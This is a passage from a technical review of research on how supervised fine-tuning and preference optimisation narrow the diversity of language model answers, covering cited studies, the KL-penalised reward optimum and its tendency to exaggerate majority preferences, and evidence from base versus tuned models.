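The comparison also doesn't isolate the number of teachers. The sources named for Instruct are three models from one company, which is not obviously a wider range than two models from two companies. The two SFT sets also differ in their prompts, reasoning traces and function calls, any of which could affect diversity. Karouzos and colleagues say that collapse "co-varies" with data composition and leave direct tests to future work, yet they advise developers who value diversity to avoid using only one or two teachers. The advice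 is probably sound, but the evidence for it is a comparison of two data mixtures in one model family, and both lineages finished with about the same low diversity.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar loss with other models. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a widely used instruction set whose answers came from a single OpenAI model. On story prompts, Self-BLEU (higher means more overlap between answers) rose from 11.4 to 22.5 for a Mistral base model and from 9.3 to 23.8 for the largest Pythia. On short constrained prompts, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5 for Mistral and from 8.4 to 35.9 for Pythia. Overlap fell only for Qwen-3-8B on stories, and only slightly. That model had already been post-trained, and it kept trying to reason step by step without being told to. A language model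 judge rated the tuned answers better.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's explanation differs from the one about teachers. They argue that a model tuned on a small data set neglects the rare patterns in it and forgets part of what it learned in pretraining. As evidence, they show that a loss function which gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens lowered Mistral's overlap on stories from 22.5 to 16.8. This is suggestive at best, because such a loss also discourages confident predictions in general and might increase variety whatever the original cause.

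If the teachers cause the loss of diversity, a student should end up about as varied as its demonstrations. If the student underweights rare patterns, it should end up less varied than they are. Both studies compare the tuned model with the model it started from rather than with the demonstrations, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

### Wording, meaning and contradiction along the way

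On WritingPrompts, the split between more varied wording and less varied meaning appeared mostly in the first stage. After SFT alone, the Think model had an EAD of 0.73 and an embedding distance of 0.24, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 after the final stage. PRISM shows the same split, with EAD rising from 0.24 to 0.74 over the whole pipeline. Wording also became less varied where answers are short or follow a fixed form, with EAD falling from 0.67 to 0.59 on news summaries and from 0.45 to 0.32 on school mathematics.

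Tuned stories' higher EAD scores may not mean that their wording is more varied, because Self-BLEU shows that overlap between answers roughly doubled in most of the models that Klypa and Cherednichenko tuned. Unlike Self-BLEU, EAD also falls when an answer repeats itself, so the most likely explanation is that each tuned story contains less repetition but shares more wording with the others. The temperature check fits this explanation, because the base model's EAD on stories rises from 0.23 to 0.36 at the recommended settings, and models sampled at low temperatures are prone to loops. The explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and prompts.

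The contradiction score is the measure closest to stance. On PRISM, it is 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for the final Think model and 0.95 for the final Instruct model, where 1 is neutral. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that Instruct has become uniform in stance as well as in form. The Instruct score falls to 0.93 at SFT and rises slightly at DPO, so if the score does reflect stance, the SFT demonstrations are again the more likely cause of the uniformity.

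A difference of about a tenth is weak evidence for that claim, because unrelated remarks and badly matched sentences also score near 1. The study's text also describes Instruct as falling below 1 on value-laden and creative tasks generally, but in the reported scores this is true only for PRISM. Instruct scores 1.05 on WildBench and 1.02 on WritingPrompts. The score can't show which views disappeared.

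### Suppressing the chain of thought

Think models differ from Instruct models in their training data, but they also reason before answering, which might itself make their answers less varied. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each Think model's reply with an empty reasoning section, which made it answer immediately.

Switching the reasoning off lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on school mathematics and 32 on geometry, but it barely changed diversity on contested values. Embedding distance on PRISM rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 in the base model. Diversity in stories rose slightly more, from 0.20 to 0.25. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights and that users cannot undo it by switching the reasoning off.

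They also state that suppressing the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, but their summarisation scores contradict this. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and on CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The summaries also got much worse. On the news articles, the share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. Since the models had never been trained to answer this way, the added variety may consist largely of different kinds of failure. The conclusion still holds for opinions, but the test covers only models that were trained with reasoning and then had it suppressed. A model trained only on the same teachers' final answers might have turned out differently.

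### Fine-tuning towards a human population

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a tuned model with the population whose answers it learns from. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If answer a has probability p(a), then

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the population's. Suppose 70% of a group favour compulsory voting and 30% oppose it. Two members drawn at random agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If a model says yes 95% of the time, two of its answers drawn at random agree with probability 0.905, so R is about 1.56. The model is too uniform for the group it represents when R is above 1, and too varied when R is below 1.

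SFT has no built-in tendency towards either error, according to their analysis. Imagine tuning the same model many times on fresh samples of the same size. Let p be the target's probabilities for the next token, and let b be the average error in the tuned models' probabilities. The expected ratio is then

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

where the variance is the scatter of the models around their own average. The variance and ‖b‖² cannot be negative, so they push towards uniformity. The last term is negative when the models put too little probability on the answers that are common in the target, and it can outweigh the others. To check this, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities, and they observed errors in both directions.

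They also prove a bound on the error:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here q is the model's distribution, and the KL divergence is averaged over the target's answers. It equals the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest possible cross-entropy. As SFT lowers the loss towards that minimum, the model's diversity has to approach the target's.

For the main experiment, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of at most 4 billion parameters on answers to opinion surveys. The answers came from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, asked a survey question, and requested the letter of one option. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. After roughly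 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

Very small training sets could narrow the range of views at first. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's score (higher is worse) rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it fell again. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this kind of narrowing to small data sets, and here more data of the same sort corrected it.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong mix of opinions. The collision probability is 0.58 whether 70% of the group favours compulsory voting and 30% opposes it, or the reverse. So Skobelev and colleagues also measured how much of the model's probability would have to move to another option to match the respondents' answers. The median was between 32% and 76% before fine-tuning and between 6% and 11% afterwards. Diversity also improved when the models were compared with respondents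 whose answers they had not trained on.

None of the survey models started out clearly too varied, so the evidence on how fine-tuning changes models that do comes from code. The same four models were fine-tuned on programs that people had submitted to programming contests, and the comparison used structural similarity because identical programs are rare. One Qwen model's ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.92 and the other's from 0.84 to 1.00, while the larger Gemma model's fell from 1.64 to 0.97. The low starting ratios are somewhat suspect because they include only outputs that were valid Python, which before fine-tuning made up 43% of one Qwen model's outputs and under 14% of the other's.

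### How both results can hold

The Olmo and survey results look opposed mainly because they use different reference points. Karouzos and colleagues measure how far a model has moved from its base model, while Skobelev and colleagues measure how far it remains from the source of its demonstrations. If a base model has a collision probability of 0.2 and its teachers have one of 0.8, a student that copies the teachers exactly falls from 5 effective answers to 1.25. That is a 75% loss by the first measure, but by the second the student's ratio is 1 and its diversity is perfectly calibrated. The survey data contained answers from thousands of people who disagreed, and training with cross-entropy reproduced that disagreement.

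It is an open question whether the Think model copied its teachers this faithfully, but it would be fairly easy to test by sampling QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 sixteen times on the PRISM prompts and computing the same embedding distance. A distance near 0.10, the Think model's value after SFT, would suggest that the teachers account for the whole loss. A much higher distance would mean that SFT had narrowed the Think model further than its data required.

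There are reasons to expect some extra narrowing in ordinary assistant training. In a survey, many respondents answer the same question, so the training data show how opinion divides. Instruction sets commonly pair a prompt with a single answer, so the model gets no direct evidence of the second most common one. The mathematical guarantee also weakens with length, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Two collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the total divergence reaches 1. In a 500-token answer, that takes an average of only 0.002 per token. The survey experiment therefore supports only the claim that small models can learn the spread of opinion in single-letter answers. It leaves open whether fine-tuning on essays by people who disagree would teach a model to argue for an equally wide range of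 positions.

How much diversity is lost also depends on the objective. Preference optimisation is designed to reach an optimum set by the reward, the starting model and the KL weight λ, not to reproduce the frequencies in its data. Skobelev and colleagues note that any gap in diversity between that optimum and human answers can remain however much preference data a developer collects.

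## Why preference optimisation favours the majority answer

Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training, preference optimisation can make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer.

### The optimum of the penalised reward

Take a single prompt. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for an answer y, and let π₀ be the model from which training starts, usually the SFT model. RLHF looks for the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

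J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is itself an average over π's answers, so everything fits under one sum:

J(π) = −λ Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log(π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ))]

This would be another KL divergence if the values π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) added up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

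The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimum, and any other distribution scores lower by λ · KL(π ‖ π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out in an appendix. The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, which explains the title of an earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

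Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

### A 60% majority

Developers usually train reward models under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share p of raters who prefer A to B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). It follows that exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p/(1−p), and therefore

tuned odds of A = starting odds of A × (p/(1−p))^(1/λ)

Suppose answer A argues for compulsory voting and answer B argues against it. The starting model gives each equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A, so the raters' odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1. With λ = 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7 to 1, and the model gives A 98.3% of the time.

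The table gives A's share of the tuned model's answers for other majorities, always with even starting odds.

| Raters preferring A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.2% | 98.2% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

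Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same result and put the usual range of λ at 0.01 to 0.1. In that range, the optimum raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. These values of λ are meaningful only when rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. A developer who rescales the reward model's scores therefore also changes the exponent.

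DPO has the same optimum. Its loss fits the probability that A wins a comparison to a logistic function of

λ · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ · log(π(B)/π₀(B))

With many comparisons of the same pair, the loss is lowest when that probability equals p, and solving for π(A)/π(B) gives the formula above.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to wording, writing that even if a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model will use one of them nearly all the time. Strictly, this is wrong when raters like both words exactly equally, because the odds then don't change at any λ. It becomes right when the reward slightly favours one word, which can happen even if the raters don't. If a reward model mistakenly scores one synonym 0.05 too high, that word's odds rise by a factor of about 1.6 at λ = 0.1, the top of the usual range, which usually leaves both words in use. At λ = 0.01,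 the bottom of the range, the factor is about 148, and the other word mostly disappears.

The winning answer can be one that takes no side. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to argue for compulsory voting, argue against it, or give a balanced survey, and 60% of raters prefer the survey to either argument. At λ = 0.1, the tuned model gives the survey 96.6% of the time and each argument 1.7% of the time. Here, a mild preference for balance is enough to produce a model close to the tuned one in the invented example at the start of this report.

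A share of 60% can also mean either that six raters in ten firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B, or that every rater slightly prefers A but judges a little erratically. The reward model assigns the same scores in both cases. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed about 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to noise. Exaggerating the majority is useful when the disagreement is noise, because it works like a vote among unreliable judges, but it does harm when the minority really does hold a different view.

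### Preference collapse and the starting model

With even starting odds and λ = 1, the tuned model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, but starting odds are seldom even. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a lopsided starting model passes its imbalance on to the tuned model even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If the starting model gives A nine times as often as B, and 60% of raters prefer A, the tuned model at λ = 1 gives A 93% of the time. If the starting model gives B nine times as often as A, the tuned model gives A only 14% of the time, even though the same 60% of raters prefer it.

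Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. At λ = 1, an answer with a starting probability close to zero remains improbable at any ordinary level of support among raters. They show that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same general family doesn't help, because the result still depends on the starting model.

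A smaller λ gives the raters more influence relative to the starting model, but it also exaggerates their preferences. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe the shape of the optimum as depending jointly on the reward, the starting model and λ. According to the 2025 version of the paper, two answers become equally likely when λ equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in starting log-probability. In the example where B starts nine times as common as A and 60% of raters prefer A, this value is log 1.5 / log 9, or about 0.18. B dominates when λ is higher than this, and A dominates when it is lower. At λ = 0.1, A has 86.5% of the answers. Varying λ mostly changes which answer is in the majority, and both are well represented only in a narrow band around 0.18.

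Xiao and colleagues found evidence that starting models are this lopsided. They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities the model gave them. Very often, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. After ordinary RLHF at λ = 1, the tuned models' preferences were still far from the reward model's, with an average KL divergence of 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for OPT.

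This is weaker evidence about opinions than it might seem. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may account for the lopsided splits. Two responses that argue for the same position can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million. The range of views depends on the total probability of all the responses that take each position. If all the responses for a given position earn the same reward, the formula applies to these totals, which may be fairly even when the probabilities within individual pairs are not.

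### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias they describe to it too. But Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising the average reward is the cause and that the penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, presenting the same optimum as proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because every answer that starts with a nonzero probability keeps one.

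That last claim is true in a sense, but it offers little benefit to minorities. At λ = 0.1, an answer preferred by 20% of raters keeps only 0.0001% of the probability.

The rest of the disagreement mostly comes from comparing the penalty with different alternatives. The KL penalty can be split in two:

−λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ · H(π) + λ · Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, so the first term rewards variety. The second rewards answers to which the starting model assigns high probability. Without these terms, the optimal model gives the highest-scoring answer every time. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a 51% majority prefers one answer, and the model would give only that answer. The KL penalty therefore makes answers more varied than they would be with no penalty.

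Slocum and colleagues compare it instead with a model that reproduces the raters' proportions. For that, the entropy term needs a weight of 1. Since one λ governs both terms, raising it to 1 also ties the model to its starting point ten to a hundred times as tightly as usual, which prevents it from learning much. Developers choose a small λ to let the model improve, and a small weight on variety comes with it. (Objectives that give the two terms separate weights are among the methods discussed later.)

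Reward maximisation with too small an entropy term exaggerates the majority, so it is misleading to say that the KL penalty causes the loss. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty's role in this more accurately. Xiao and colleagues are right about a separate distortion, which the starting model introduces through the penalty.

Another dispute concerns the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising J amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the model's own answers. This measure penalises a model only slightly for missing a whole region of π*, but heavily for writing answers that π* makes very unlikely. Researchers therefore call this direction, the reverse KL, "mode-seeking". Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to it, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes approximating the opposite direction as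 a remedy.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that mode-seeking arises when the model is too simple to match its target. A sufficiently flexible model can reach π* exactly, where both directions of the divergence are zero. If π* puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a model that matches it exactly will too. They also show that switching the penalty to the forward direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), changes the optimum but does not guarantee variety.

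Their title suggests that collapse is built into the objective, which clearly holds for one of the two cases they analyse. When rewards are unequal and λ is very small, the optimum is extreme. For example, at λ = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 10^43. When rewards are equal, as when a program marks every correct answer 1, the optimum keeps the starting odds between correct answers whatever λ is. It preserves any existing imbalance without creating one, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. This is a limitation if the aim is to represent all correct answers.

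### What training produces short of the optimum

All of this describes the distribution that training would reach if it ran to completion. Real training stops early, uses finite samples and changes probabilities indirectly, through the network's weights, so it can produce more or less variety than the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. At the optimum, the odds between the two numbers should stay the same as before training, but all except one of the runs with an ordinary penalty collapsed onto a single number. Most collapsed onto 1, which the untrained model favoured, so a very lopsided start could in principle explain those runs. It cannot explain the runs that collapsed onto 2, because no value of λ makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely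 one.

The analysis by Sinha and colleagues suits this case better than the optimum does. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes, with probabilities given by a softmax (exponentiated scores, rescaled to add up to 1), and follow the gradient of the average reward in small steps. For outcomes i and j the odds then change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Two equally good outcomes have equal advantages, but the more probable one gets the larger push because its advantage is multiplied by its own probability. Suppose a model begins with 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong answer. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 10%, the odds between the correct ones have risen from 1.5 to about 2.2, and when it reaches 1% they are about 4.8. An early lead, even one gained by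 luck in sampling, tends to grow.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a model using GRPO, which scores each sample against the average of its group, and added an entropy bonus. Choosing evenly among the paths would lead to the first destination five times in six. The trained model went there nearly every time, although it had found both destinations early in training. Something similar could presumably happen to a position with fewer familiar phrasings, but the experiment involved no language.

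Their claim that collapse is inevitable under expected return, whatever the algorithm, goes further than this supports. When two answers earn the same reward, every mixture of them has the same average reward, so the objective does not favour any of them. The factor pᵢ comes from taking plain gradient steps on softmax scores. A natural-gradient method, which corrects for how probabilities respond to those scores, would leave the odds between the two answers unchanged. Their theorem also covers only the average reward without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the answer whose probability has risen most relative to the starting model is penalised most, and training to convergence would restore the starting odds.

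At small λ, though, that correction is very weak. If two answers start out equally likely and the odds drift to 100 to 1, their penalties at λ = 0.001 differ by less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer. A training run can easily end before the correction has any visible effect.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a further reason for collapse at small λ, which applies when the model cannot represent the optimum exactly. Suppose half of a starting model's answers are valid, and training can reach only two results. One always gives the same valid answer, which had a starting probability of 1%. The other keeps all the valid answers in their original proportions but is wrong 1% of the time. The varied model has the higher penalised reward at λ = 0.01 (0.984 to 0.954), but the narrow one does at λ = 0.001 (0.995 to 0.989). Kruszewski and colleagues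 may therefore have a point about mode-seeking, since no one has shown that language models can reach the optimum in practice. The paper offers this mechanism as a qualitative prediction.

Finite data causes a problem specific to DPO, because the derivation assumed many comparisons of the same two answers. When a pair has only one recorded comparison, the preferred answer's observed share is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the odds of that answer grow without limit. The end of training or the influence of other examples stops the growth, and λ no longer determines where it stops.

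Incomplete training can also leave a model with more varied answers than it would give at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' conversations with a learned reward model, then measured its answers to creative questions. With GRPO, semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while EAD rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of functionally different answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. The Olmo models that went straight to verifiable rewards also stayed varied, although an optimum without a KL penalty can be a single answer.

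Kirk and colleagues found that a larger λ reduced diversity further, which is hard to explain with the formula for the optimum. This is a good reason not to read the table of majorities above as a forecast for any particular model. The table shows what the objective rewards, but how far a given model moves in that direction has to be measured.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

So far the raters' preferences have been taken as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that those preferences already lean towards conventional answers. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better, and Zhang and colleagues expect the same of people who rate text. They model the reward as

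r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y)

plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real quality, π₀ is a base model whose probabilities stand in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/λ) · exp(r_true(y)/λ)

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters, and it has the same effect as a low sampling temperature. If the starting odds between two such answers are 60 to 40 and α is 0.57, the likelier answer's share rises to 65% at λ = 1 and to 94% at λ = 0.1. Unlike in the synonym example, equal quality no longer keeps the odds unchanged, because the more familiar answer now has an advantage.

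The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure predictability and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

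It is less clear that the raters were responding to familiarity. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, completeness and organisation, and a base model often assigns higher probability to well-written text. The regression may therefore attribute to typicality some of the effect of good writing.

The estimate also fits the formula less neatly than the example suggests, because Zhang and colleagues computed log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose one of two 200-token answers has a log-probability 0.1 higher per token. At λ = 0.1 and α = 0.57, a bias that depends on the per-token average multiplies the odds of the more predictable answer by about 1.8, while one that depends on the total multiplies them by more than 10^49. The data are much stronger evidence that a bias exists than they are for any particular amount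 of collapse, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) still lists typicality bias as one proposed cause among others.

Zhang and colleagues' derivation also starts from the base model, while the penalty in an ordinary pipeline is measured against the SFT model. If what raters find familiar follows the base model's probabilities, the optimum becomes the SFT model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability to the power α/λ. Preference optimisation would then pull the model back towards the base model's most likely answers, including some that SFT had made less common.

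## Whether next-token training already contains the narrowing

Typicality bias can only strengthen a base model's existing preferences, so its effect depends on how strong those preferences are before tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn to give similar answers during pretraining and that tuning only reveals or magnifies this similarity. They suggest that the similarity may even follow from the training objective, in which case changing post-training alone would do little to restore variety.

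### Three meanings of "inherent"

The claim that narrowing is inherent in next-token training can mean that the loss function rewards narrow predictions, that the training text is narrow in certain contexts, so an accurate model must be narrow there too, or that a model learns its text imperfectly and loses the rare answers. Any of these could be true without the others.

The loss function does not reward narrowness. If p(y) is the share of writers who continue a text with y, and q(y) is the model's probability for y, the average loss is

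−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the writers, so training cannot change it. The KL term is zero only when q equals p, so the true distribution is the only optimum. In the earlier example, where writers split 60/40 between two continuations of a sentence, the loss is 0.67 for a model that matches the split, 0.98 for one that predicts 90/10, and infinite for one that gives the minority continuation zero probability. Being narrower than the text therefore raises a model's loss, so the objective alone gives no reason to expect narrowing.

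But p depends on the preceding words, and it can be much wider in some contexts than in others. Suppose ten kinds of writer, in equal numbers, complete the phrase "Time is a", and each kind has its own favourite image, which it uses 80% of the time. Those three words don't indicate the kind of writer, so if a base model has learned the text perfectly and is given only them, each favourite appears in 8% of its completions. If a developer then tunes the model to write as only one kind, that kind's favourite appears in 80% of completions, even though the model's probabilities for completions given each kind of writer haven't changed.

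The model learns the narrow habits of each kind of writer from the pretraining text, and tuning selects one kind. If the ten kinds of writer each held a different opinion instead, nine of those opinions would almost vanish from the tuned model's default answers. They would still be in the model, and a prompt that called up another kind of writer could bring them back.

Imperfect learning is harder to assess. If one writer in a thousand gives an answer, a sample of 500 texts has a 61% chance of missing it, and a model that copied the sample's frequencies would never give it. Fortier and colleagues cite research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained on the output of earlier models progressively lost the tails of the original distribution. Training once on human text is a milder case. Cross-entropy also works against narrowing, because it penalises a model heavily for giving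 too little probability to something that occurs and only lightly for spreading some probability over things that don't. A model too simple to fit its text may therefore end up too varied, and the small models Skobelev and colleagues trained on artificial languages did err in both directions.

### What tuned models lose

In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1, cut them off at 40 tokens, and grouped those with similar spelling. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. Liu ran the same test on two model families whose developers had published intermediate checkpoints.

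| Model | Average groups (out of 10) | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT (Tulu 3) | 9.02 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after all Tulu 3 stages | 9.31 | 0.5% |

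Tuning made Qwen's answers much more alike, Mistral's somewhat more alike, and Llama's barely more alike. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but SFT and DPO each reduced the number of groups by about 0.6 in the Mistral family, and the later stages of Tulu 3 slightly raised it. The drop in Qwen is too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence of what tuning does in general.

The grouping method is a weak point. It divides the number of adjacent character pairs that two answers share by the number that occur in either, and puts answers that score 0.4 or more in the same group. By this measure, "Yes, voting should be compulsory" and "No, voting should not be compulsory" score about 0.8 and count as the same answer. Two of the earlier replies, one about state force and one about keeping voting optional, agree with each other but score about 0.1 and count as different. When Liu grouped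 the tuned Qwen answers by mutual entailment instead, they averaged 4.7 to 5.4 groups, depending on the classifier, but there is no matching figure for the base model.

The 40-token limit may matter even more. On 50 of the questions, the tuned model's answers formed 3.02 groups at 40 tokens, 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200, so many answers may have been grouped together at 40 tokens only because they opened the same way. Even at 200 tokens, 8% of questions still produced a single group, compared with roughly none for the base model, so a smaller difference remains. Liu's main text and appendix also report different effects for the similarity threshold. In the main text, the share of single-group questions rises as the threshold gets stricter, which is impossible because a stricter threshold merges fewer answers. Given these problems, the fall from 9.26 to 3.58 does not show a 61% loss of views.

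*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) mostly avoided the problem of comparing texts by using tasks with a known ideal. It tested the Llama 3.1 base model and four tuned versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One task was to give a random whole number from 0 to 10, where an ideal model would give each number equally often. On a chi-squared measure, the tuned versions were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models, and Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time. Of the tuned versions, the one trained with SFT alone was closest to an even spread.

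The number 7 was also the base model's most common answer, by a much smaller margin. Here tuning seems to have magnified a preference from pretraining. When writing ten numbers in a row, the tuned models most often produced no repeats, while the base models most often produced three, as a random process does.

The same models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and choose the best reply. At 70 billion parameters, the base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and the tuned versions lost 21 to 50 more than they won. In a hiding game, the base model won 51 more rounds per hundred than it lost, while the best tuned version won only 6 more. The ideal result was 71.

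West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest on four topics. Crowdworkers picked a base model's poem as the most original every time and never as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Preference data from raters like these would push a model away from its more original poems.

These comparisons are good evidence that tuning narrows models, because each tuned version shares its pretraining with the base model. But they don't show that the base model had the full human range. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models with people and found that no model reached human-like diversity. Models with preference optimisation were generally less diverse than models with instruction tuning alone.

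Murthy and colleagues created different simulated people by raising the temperature to as high as 2 or by describing a person in the prompt. In one task, the simulated people named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The researchers then compared how much one person's two answers differed with how much answers differed between people. These correspond to variation within and between personas. In another task, the simulated people judged which of two animals, or two politicians, was more like a third, and a clustering model estimated whether the population held more than one concept of each. Among real participants, the estimated probability of more than one concept was 69% for politicians and 43% for animals.

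Four of their five pairs compared an instruction-tuned model with a preference-tuned one, so those pairs can't show what SFT had removed. The fifth compared the Llama 2 base model with its chat version. The base model also fell short of the human range, so some of that range may already be missing after pretraining. But the base model had 7 billion parameters and had to answer with six-digit colour codes, while human participants clicked on a colour, so it may have been failing at the task itself.

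### Favourites that a base model already has

The latent convergence hypothesis is that a base model already tends toward a few answers in some contexts, and that tuning or a suitable prompt brings out this tendency. This would explain how tuning can narrow a model's answers without teaching it any particular answer.

Fortier and colleagues first tested when answers become similar by sampling 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from several Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 checkpoints. After SFT alone, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request was already between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 after the last stage. The set of requests with the most uniform answers changed little from one stage to the next. These results fit the large losses at SFT in Olmo 3, but the test included no base model, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or merely exposed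 it. The requests also came from a set known for producing similar answers.

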